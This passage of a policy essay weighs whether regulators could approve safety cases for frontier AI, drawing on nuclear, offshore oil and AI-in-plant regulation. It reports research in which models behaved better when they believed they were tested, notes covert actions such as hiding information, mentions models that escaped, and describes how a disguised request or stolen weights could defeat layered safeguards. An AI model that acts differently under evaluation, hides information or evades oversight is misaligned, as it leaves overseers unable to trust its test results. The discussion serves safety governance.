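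A developer can also show what it rewarded the model for during training. Anthropic says it will check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, and will describe the process in its Risk Reports. This should be useful, but the checks aim to find serious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect, so the argument for trusting Claude would rest partly on Claude's own judgement. Clymer and colleagues treat reliance on AI reviewers as a fourth kind of argument, which they call deference. Such an argument is only as strong as the case for trusting the reviewer.

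Buhl and colleagues observed that none of the alternatives to inability arguments had well-established supporting methods or had been tried in the real world. Developers would have to start relying on these alternatives once models had become dangerous enough for a mistake to matter most. Models have now reached that point for cyberattacks.

Long arguments have a further weakness. If a case depends on ten claims, and a reader is 95% sure of each, the reader should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true, assuming the errors are unrelated. Adding detail makes a case easier to check, but every extra claim that the conclusion needs is another that could be false.

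### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer tests a model in *n* trials and sees no failures. Let *p* be the chance of failure in any one trial. The model passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, so if the trials are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were large, a clean record would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* that survives is the solution of

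(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so −*np* ≈ −3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The table applies the rule to two sizes of test. The last column, explained below, assumes that the model recognises 99% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those.

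| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in a billion uses at that rate | Upper limit if the model recognises 99% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 0.03% |

A rate of 3,000 failures in a billion uses would be excellent if the failures were rude answers, but terrible if they were usable instructions for making a pathogen. To meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one catastrophe in ten million years on a clean record alone, the developer would need 30 million years of operation without one. It therefore has to test for smaller events that would come before a disaster, such as an attempt to leave a test environment. It then has to argue, on grounds other than the rule of three, that no disaster could happen without those events.

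The rule also assumes that the developer planned one test and reported the result. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of exactly 3/*n*. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean record. A reviewer who sees only that version would be badly misled. The trials must also be independent. A million trials made by rewording each of 1,000 scenarios a thousand times may be worth little more than 1,000 trials.

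The biggest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If they leave out 1% of the situations that arise in real use, the model might fail in all of those, so the overall failure rate could be about 1% however many trials the developer runs without a failure. That is more than 3,000 times the limit in the table for a million trials. Attackers increase the risk because they search for inputs that the tests missed. A prompt that would turn up by chance once in a billion conversations hardly affects the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

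### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. In OpenAI's o3, the average rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that the models acted covertly less often when they believed this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

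The rule of three can show how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it thinks a situation is real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which it does with probability *r*. It then fails a trial with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, so a clean record shows only that

*p* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)), approximately.

If the model recognises 99% of tests (*r* = 99%), a million trials provide as much evidence as 10,000 unrecognised ones, and a thousand provide as much as ten. If it recognised every test, the trials would show nothing about how it behaves in use. Nobody knows *r* for a particular model, but it probably rises with capability, so a more capable model could fail fewer tests while its results provide weaker evidence of safety.

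A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the summer of 2026, Claude models entered real systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. A tester who knows that a model's beliefs affect its behaviour therefore can't be sure whether the results make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Testers can reduce the problem by building trials from records of real use, or by altering the model's internal activity so that it is less likely to notice a test. Anthropic tried the second method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported in the system card that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, which is a good reason to make such checks routine. But they lower *r* by an unknown amount, so a safety case that relied on behaviour tests would need to estimate how much recognition remained.

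### The safety engineers' objections

Test recognition is one of several obstacles that Buhl and colleagues listed in 2024. They also pointed out that frontier models are opaque and that people use them for almost anything, so an assessor can't go through the possible accidents one by one, as an engineer might for a pump. Experts disagreed about how much assurance the existing methods gave, and Buhl and colleagues expected the disagreement to grow. Most of the institutional obstacles concerned review. Someone other than the writer has to look for flaws in the case, but the most independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, usually have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models than the company's own safety team. Even in older industries there was little hard evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners thought they did.

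Feakins and colleagues, who come to safety cases from the older industries, complain that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name without much of its content. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, but the comparison gives no support unless they also adopt the techniques those industries use. If they don't, Feakins and colleagues think they should describe what they produce as evidence presented at deployment.

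Besides the late start and the missing argument described earlier, they find several more specific faults:

- Some researchers want to turn successful cases into fixed standards, although the point of a safety case is to let the argument fit the system.
- Some divide the work into separate cases, for instance one for pretraining, which hides how a decision at one stage affects the risks at another.
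- One influential proposal treats a company's organisation and training culture as relevant mainly to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a careful organisation matters more when the system is powerful and opaque.
- The definitions of harm are unclear. If a developer has given a model slightly the wrong goal, it isn't obvious whether that is already a hazard or becomes one only when the damage could reach billions of dollars.

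They propose starting with a hazard analysis, well before the model is finished. The developer lists the events that could cause harm and removes the causes it can. Where it can't remove a cause, it makes the event less likely or less severe. It then records the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The developer tracks all this in a hazard log until it retires the system.

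Their small example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these from training data that is too large for anyone to remove everything relevant, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds the technique that Schoen and colleagues tested. The risk owner has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects, since training a model on human preferences can make it more likely to flatter users. In the full diagram, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophe. Two hazardous events appear below it: help with such weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. The developer has to show how it controls each event during development, at deployment and afterwards.

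This would be a clear improvement on most of what developers publish. A company would have to explain why it chose a training method and name the person who decided to accept a risk. But the evidence at the bottom of the diagram comes from the same research on refusals, tests and monitoring that AI researchers already use, so the better structure doesn't make that evidence stronger. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the numerical methods of safety engineering to work poorly for systems this uncertain.

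Their answer to the problem of enormous harms is also incomplete. Risk usually combines probability with severity, so if the harm is human extinction, even a negligible probability seems to give an infinite risk. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety they add. To apply it, the company has to estimate how much safety a measure adds. If the harm is extinction, almost no cost would be grossly disproportionate, and a company could seldom stop under this principle.

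### The cases that developers have published

Anthropic's October 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is probably the best-known attempt to make this kind of argument about a model in use. The company put the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals (a trustworthiness argument) and that it couldn't carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed (an inability argument).

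METR reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed with its conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. This result is reassuring for most purposes, but it would be awkward for a regulator, because under the usual definition a safety case's argument must justify its conclusion. An official who thought the model was safe but the case was flawed would have to decide whether the law required a safe model or a sound case.

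Anthropic had promised something similar for more capable models. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. More recently the company has produced Risk Reports. The writer of a risk report can simply say how dangerous a system seems, whereas the writer of a safety case has to argue that it is safe enough. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued for risk reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), and Feakins and colleagues relay his worry that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has made a related criticism of safety cases in older industries.

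A regulator might well prefer a frank risk report to a polished safety case. It would then have to decide for itself whether the stated risk was acceptable, which is arguably its job already. But companies might become less frank once an unfavourable rating could delay a product.

The company's own standards wouldn't give a regulator a stable test. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and new versions took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible in a fast-moving field, but a case that shows compliance with the April version may be little evidence of compliance with the July version.

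### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing how a company might use safety cases before a model is finished. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

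卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors the run. The team also has to track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
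3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

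Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run hold them accountable for its safety case and any incident. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. This is sensible because a misaligned model could otherwise pass its faults on to its successors.

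The automatic pause is an improvement because it is more dependable than expecting staff to act. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had given staff 30 minutes to establish that a critical alert was a false alarm, after which they were "expected to pause the activity". As described, though, the automatic pause happens only if nobody acknowledges the alert, so an engineer who acknowledged it and then misjudged it could apparently let the run continue.

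The dissenting report may be the most valuable part, because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. Clymer and colleagues had recommended something similar, a "risk case" to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They are right to correct the history, but that doesn't show that a second opinion is useless.

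A bigger question is whether the company would listen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), republishing a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the models escaped. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The guidelines would have put such a warning in writing and required the team to reply, but nobody would have had to agree with it. A serious dissent also takes time to write, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care.

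Within two weeks of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI had dismissed three of the people best qualified to write such a dissent. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had each been the lead author of an early sketch of an AI safety case. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warn that the company's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accuses them of a breach of trust over sensitive information and says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. But if employees believe dissent is risky, they will write mild dissenting reports, and readers outside the company will have no way to tell whether a report is mild because the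 training run was safe or because its writers were afraid.

### What a regulator could approve today

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If a leading developer doesn't think it can write a full safety case yet, developers would submit less than a full one under a law that required them now.

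Some narrower claims seem provable. A developer can argue that a model well behind the frontier is unable to cause serious harm. It can also show, with ordinary engineering tests, that a training environment has no open internet connection and that a pause works when someone triggers it. A reviewer can check both test results without knowing the model's goals. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to narrow their safety cases, for instance by covering one application instead of general release. A developer might show that a model is safe enough for a hundred vetted security firms long before it could show the same for everyone with an account.

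A developer could also argue that a new model adds little risk beyond that of models already on the market. Such comparisons are easier to support than absolute claims, and self-driving car companies often compare their cars with human drivers. But nobody may ever have shown that the older models are safe. If a regulator allowed each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

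Approval at launch would usually require the claim that a frontier model, with tools and open to the public, poses an acceptably low risk of catastrophe. No published argument soundly supports that claim. The safeguards might hold and the model might be trustworthy, but the evidence for both comes largely from tests, which have the problems described above.

### Premature approval or a model that waits

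Opponents of approval conclude from this that the requirement is premature, while supporters conclude that a company should not release a model until it can show that the model is safe.

Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and say that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers clearly what they expect. But they also write that sufficiently advanced systems should not be deployed until an adequate case is possible. On this view, governments need not wait for better safety techniques before requiring a safety case, because developers who can't yet make one would hold back the model.

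These positions are compatible because they address different problems. Approval is premature if reviewers can't tell a good case from a bad one, since their refusals then don't indicate whether a case is sound. But if reviewers can tell, and they find a specific flaw in every case they see, the system is working as intended when they refuse. Frontier AI currently has some of both problems. There is no agreed limit on risk, so borderline decisions are arbitrary. But a competent reviewer could already point out that a particular case relies on tests the model probably recognised as tests, or on a safeguard that somebody recently bypassed, and the developer could then work on that flaw.

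Developers can wait, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at about the same time that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Both decisions may have been right, since the companies had different models and safeguards, but each company decided for itself how much evidence was enough. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

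Still, a missing proof of safety is a weaker reason to refuse a model than evidence of danger. Most models released to the public so far had no sound safety case and have not caused a catastrophe. In the formula from the second section, a regulator that refused every model would catch all the dangerous ones, so *a* would be 1, but *d* would include the lost benefits of all the safe ones. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a model with a new and dangerous ability, such as the critical cyber capability that OpenAI suspected in Astra, than for a modest improvement on a model that millions of people already use. For the more dangerous kind, a regulator could approve the limited uses that the safety case supports and give the developer a list of gaps to close before general release.

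## How nuclear and offshore oil regulators approve safety cases

British nuclear regulators approve projects in steps and give companies a list of gaps to close along the way. Since the 1990s, oil companies have had to get a safety case accepted before running a platform in British waters. Both industries' records include good results and serious complaints.

### Building a reactor in Britain

Hinkley Point C, the power station that the French company EDF is building in Somerset, has been through most of the approval process. In 2007 British regulators began an optional assessment of the reactor's design, which took more than five years. The companies behind a design pay for its assessment, typically tens of millions of pounds in regulators' fees.

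EDF's subsidiary NNB GenCo also needed a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence mostly concerns the company and the site. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant needs a suitable site, a competent board, and enough expert staff of its own to understand the reactor and supervise contractors. The applicant may need control of the land for several hundred years. ONR charges the applicant for its work.

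NNB GenCo received its licence for Hinkley in November 2012, about 16 months after applying. The licence has 36 standard conditions, and NNB GenCo notes that most require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety without specifying them. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* states that breaking a condition is an offence.

The licence did not give NNB GenCo full permission to build, as the trade report *ONR Granted Nuclear Site Licence For Hinkley Point C* (2012) pointed out. NNB GenCo has to divide the work into stages separated by "hold points", where it stops until it has shown that it is ready to continue. ONR chooses which hold points also need its permission, and one of these was the pouring of the first concrete that mattered for nuclear safety. NNB GenCo applied on 16 December 2016, and ONR completed its assessment the following March.

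The procedure for installing the first reactor vessel, described in ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), shows who checks what:

1. The company writes a case for going past the hold point.
2. Its internal regulator, a group of employees who review the project's safety, reports on whether it agrees.
3. The company's Nuclear Safety Committee considers both documents. In this case it was content for the work to go ahead in September 2024.
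4. ONR examines whether the company followed its process rigorously and whether the evidence supports its decision. If so, ONR gives consent.

At this stage, ONR largely checks the company's own review. This avoids much duplicated work, but it depends on the internal reviewers being willing to object. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs have a similar structure, with a dissenting report and a veto for senior leaders, but no outside body has to consent at the end.

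ONR also lets construction continue while design questions are still open. The design assessment left about 700 findings for the builder to resolve, each linked to a milestone. Lowry (2021) reproduces a reply in which ONR said that 383 were still open in December 2020, two years after the company asked to pour the concrete base under the first reactor. An AI regulator could use the same method, but only if a developer's work has natural stopping points. A nuclear builder can pour concrete before settling a question about the control system, but an AI developer has to settle whether people will misuse a model before giving everyone access to it.

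Reusing a design doesn't necessarily make licensing faster. Sizewell C, which will use nearly the same design as Hinkley, applied for its licence in 2020 and received it in May 2024. Sizewell C (2024) describes it as the first licence for a new nuclear power project since Hinkley's. ONR had finished most of its assessment by 2022, but the company still had to settle its ownership of the land and a shareholder agreement. The length of an approval process is therefore a poor measure of how long the safety review took.

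### What counts as safe enough

ONR's inspectors judge a safety case against a set of principles, which ONR is now revising. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), tells inspectors to apply the principles in proportion to the risk and to examine samples of a case instead of checking every page. Most of the principles aren't legal requirements, and a company may propose another method if it achieves equivalent safety.

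The main legal duty is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a backup pump would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people by one in 100,000. Over 60 years, it would save an expected 0.06 lives. If the regulator values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £120,000. If it treats a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company must install the pump unless it costs more than £1.2 million. A real calculation would also include the costs of evacuation and clean-up, and engineers would first check whether good practice already requires such a pump.

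ONR also uses numerical thresholds to decide which risks to examine most closely. If the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people is above one in 100,000, the risk is normally unacceptable. If it is below one in ten million and the estimate is credible, ONR considers further scrutiny not worthwhile, and inspectors stop asking for improvements. In between, the company has to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce the risk. Buhl and colleagues also used one in ten million to illustrate a limit for AI, but they treated it as the most risk a developer could run, and they applied it to a disaster ten times as deadly.

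An AI regulator could borrow this scale fairly easily, but it couldn't place a frontier model on it. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. ONR's principles give some guidance, since inspectors may focus more on how bad an accident could be than on its estimated probability when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain.

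### The American rulebook

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also makes the applicant prove that a reactor is safe, but it relies much more on detailed rules. The applicant submits a safety analysis report, which describes the design and how the plant would respond to a range of accidents. NRC staff check the report against federal regulations and a published plan that sets out what reviewers should look for and accept. They send the applicant questions, and an independent committee of experts reviews the most important applications. The commission then decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected.

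The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing review for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took from March 2008 to February 2012. The commissioners approved the reactors by four votes to one. The chairman voted against because the licence did not require the company to make the changes that the Fukushima accident had shown were needed.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted its first design at the end of 2016, and the NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the 12,000-page application. The NRC later reviewed a more powerful version of the design in under two years. Much of the cost of a first approval seems to come from working out what the applicant has to prove about a new kind of design.

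With detailed rules, a company knows in advance what will pass, and outsiders can more easily see whether the regulator is treating companies alike. But the NRC wrote most of its rules for large water-cooled reactors, so designers of other kinds often have to ask for exemptions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) argues that British law suits new technologies such as AI better because it sets goals and doesn't have to wait for detailed standards to mature. ONR has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. The drawback of goal-setting law is that inspectors need good judgement about whatever the rules don't cover, which for frontier AI would be almost everything.

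### Three barriers and one flood

Both countries require several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. ONR lists five: preventing faults, detecting them early, stopping them from becoming accidents, limiting a severe accident, and protecting people if radioactive material escapes. It wants these layers to be as independent of one another as possible.

Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

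1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

This is why layers are so attractive. Three fairly ordinary barriers seem to provide protection that no engineer could get from one. But now suppose that once in every 1,000 times, something disables all three barriers at once. The chance of total failure becomes

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000.

The plant is about a thousand times less safe than the first calculation suggested, although each barrier on its own is almost as reliable as before. Adding a fourth barrier that the same event would disable hardly helps. Engineers often describe the problem by the share of each barrier's failures that come from a common cause:

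| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators, along with electrical panels that distributed their power. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but too many were in places that the same wave could reach. ONR therefore has separate guidance for inspectors on redundancy, diversity and segregation (ONR). Redundancy means having spares, diversity means using spares of a different kind, and segregation means keeping them apart.

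AI developers also rely on layers, such as a model's refusals, a filter, and staff who ban accounts. If each layer misses one dangerous request in 100, all three will miss only one in a million if they fail independently, but several things can make them fail together. The filter is often a language model too, so a disguised request that gets past the main model may also get past the filter. If staff rely on the filter's alerts, they won't look at the requests it misses. A thief who steals the model's weights avoids both the filter and the staff, and can probably train the model to stop refusing.

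A regulator could measure some of this dependence by testing the filter only on requests that have already got past the model's refusals. Suppose the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests overall but only 60% of the ones the model fails to refuse. One request in 250 then gets through both layers, not the one in 10,000 that the separate figures suggest. Even this estimate is optimistic, because attackers, unlike floods, deliberately look for a trick that defeats every layer.

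Safeguards on a single model are therefore unlikely to be independent. Barriers that work without that model or related models are more likely to be, such as a test machine with no physical network connection, or a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA before filling them. A developer that multiplies failure rates in its safety case should have to show why no common cause would invalidate the result.

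### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had several layers of protection, but the explosion disabled most of them. It wrecked the control room and knocked out much of the power. Staff had earlier switched the fire pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire.

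In 1990 the public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, found that government inspections had been far too superficial. Inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, so Cullen recommended moving inspections to the Health and Safety Executive. He also recommended that every operator write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. Regulations followed in 1992, and by late 1995 no platform could legally operate without an accepted case.

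No oil platform in British waters has had a disaster on that scale since. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three from the previous section, 34 years without such a disaster show only that the rate is probably below one every 11 years. Britain had one, Piper Alpha, in its first 13 years of North Sea oil. Going 34 years without another would be fairly surprising if nothing had improved, but luck could still explain it.

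Leaks are a more useful measure because there are many more of them. The number of serious gas and oil leaks fell by roughly half between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. But systematic recording began only in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no reliable count from before the reforms for comparison. In 1995, official evaluators could ask companies what they had changed, but it was too early to say much about the effect on accidents.

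Several other things changed at about the same time. Companies installed better shutdown valves on pipelines, the regulator changed, and managers who remembered Piper Alpha had strong reason to be careful. The leak figures can't be used to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of safety cases, or the effect of writing a case from the effect of needing permission. Serious leaks also rose from 61 to 85 in one year, 2009–10, when every platform had an accepted case. A few years earlier, a large inspection programme had found that companies often neglected safety-critical equipment. ONR warns in its own principles that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe.

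The offshore record therefore gives moderate support for the whole package of reforms, but only weak support for the idea that approval was the part that mattered. It also shows that a government can introduce the requirement across an existing industry within a few years without shutting it down. This is relevant to AI because any new law would also have to deal with products already in use.

### Regulators that were too close or too slow

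Japan's reactors needed government approval too. In 2012 an independent commission appointed by parliament called the Fukushima accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the agency did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the early 1990s, another official body decided that plants need not prepare for a long power failure, and asked the power companies to help write the justification.

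People often call this regulatory capture, when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Approval probably made the consequences worse, because the public took a licence to mean that someone independent had checked the plant. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with one outside the industry ministry. In 2024 the new regulator formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, which shows that its approval is not just a formality.

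The bodies that test AI have a similar conflict of interest. Britain's AISI belongs to a department trying to expand the AI industry, and America's CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The conflict is less serious while they only test and advise, but a government that wanted to give them the power to approve models would have good reason to move them out of those departments first.

Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States have recently been criticized as too strict. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In Britain, a government taskforce published 47 recommendations for faster and cheaper regulation in November 2025, and the government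 accepted all of them in March 2026, according to ONR.

Hinkley Point C shows why it is hard to say how much of the cost the regulator caused. Its managing director said in 2024 that British rules had required 7,000 changes to the design, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. These changes would have cost far more than ONR's fees. But he was explaining an overrun of billions of pounds, and Britain also lacked experienced workers and suppliers because it had not built a reactor for decades. One of the taskforce's best-known examples, about £700 million for measures to protect fish at Hinkley, came from environmental rules, not reactor safety rules.

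Slow approval can also lead to deaths. A country that builds fewer reactors may burn more coal and gas, and the resulting air pollution kills people who aren't counted in any nuclear safety case. The same concern applies to AI approval, because delaying a medical or security tool could also cause harm that goes uncounted. It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made nuclear power cheaper or less safe. A regulator under orders to hurry might drop only unnecessary questions, or it might drop one that would have revealed the risk of another accident like Fukushima.

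### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many of them concern weapons, arms races and international treaties, which have little to do with approving a power station. The works on domestic safety are newer and, in Hatz's view, quite optimistic that governments can adapt existing methods. They recommend continuous oversight, an agency with deep technical expertise, and reporting of near misses. In one of them, Wasil and colleagues propose that developers show their risks are below set limits.

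Critics of the comparison say that AI is general-purpose software, changes quickly, is mostly in private hands and lacks an agreed set of risks. Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still provide concepts, help people spot policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that approving AI safety cases would work, and the differences matter a great deal to that question. Hatz also repeats the caution that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can check how the last 60 years would have gone without nuclear licensing.

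Buhl and colleagues raised the two differences that matter most for approval. Frontier models are opaque, and people use them for almost anything. A reactor's designers can list the ways it might fail, and an inspector can examine everything around it because it stays in one place and does one job.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has started working out how to assess AI inside nuclear plants. Its work provides evidence of how a nuclear regulator would treat AI, which people comparing the two fields usually have to guess.

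### AI inside a nuclear plant

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. British nuclear regulators normally want two kinds of evidence about safety software: that its makers followed good practice at every stage, and that independent checks confirm the result. Both are weak for AI. Good practice is still changing, and following it doesn't remove faults as it does in ordinary code, because the model's behaviour comes from its training data and not from a design that someone can inspect. Independent reviewers mostly have to rely on testing, which has the limits described in the previous section.

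Adelard recommends that nuclear companies using AI design the rest of the system so that the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong. It doesn't conclude that they should avoid AI. A company can limit what the AI is able to do, add a conventional system that overrules it, or have a person check its answers. Having a person check is a useful safeguard only if they can notice the error and have time to act. Adelard warns that companies sometimes give someone this role mainly to take the blame.

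ONR tested this approach between September 2025 and March 2026 in a "sandbox", where regulators and companies worked through mock safety cases together. Each AI system did one narrow task, learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before use.

| Task | Target or performance | What else protects the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-ray images of welds | Detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence | An expert checks every image flagged as seriously defective and a sample of the rest |
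| Measure how runny radioactive sludge is | Get at least two of every three drops right | Qualified staff decide how full to make each container |
| Pick out items of radioactive waste | About 80% detection so far | A separate radiation detector checks the items the AI picks |

These figures would be very poor for a system that had to keep a reactor safe by itself, but they may be acceptable here because other people and equipment share the work. ONR found no fundamental reason why the ideas would conflict with existing rules, though it stressed that this was not a formal decision and that much depends on the detailed design.

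However, the backups protect better against false alarms than against misses. In the weld example, an expert checks every weld that the AI rejects but only some of those it clears. The radiation detector, as described, confirms the items that the AI picks out, so it might not catch one that the AI overlooks. A safety case would have to explain how missed items would be caught. The same applies to an AI developer whose staff investigate only the conversations that a filter has flagged.

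The companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades systems by how much they can do without a person, how much harm a failure could cause, and how easily someone would notice the failure. An AI that gives information gets a low rating for autonomy, but it could still be dangerous if it misled an operator about something critical. Fully autonomous systems get the highest rating. Adelard wants regulators to first develop their methods on systems with limited control, and says AI may be unsuitable for some safety-critical jobs.

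By these standards, a frontier agent with internet access would be one of the hardest systems to approve, because it acts on its own, its mistakes can look plausible, and the harm could be severe. Adelard also thinks that almost any change to a model's training would require revalidating it completely, and frontier developers update their models constantly. ONR is somewhat more hopeful. It sees signs that good system design could make some uses of AI demonstrably safe, but it is considering systems inside a plant whose other parts it already regulates.

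ONR's approach would work best for AI used inside the company that built it, because the developer controls the machines, the network and who has access. A reviewer could accept that the model might misbehave and ask what would happen if it did. The approach could also work for a hospital or bank that uses a model for one defined job. When a model is on general release, no one is responsible for the whole surrounding system, so no one could write the part of the safety case that ONR relies on most.

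## How aircraft are certified, and what delegation did

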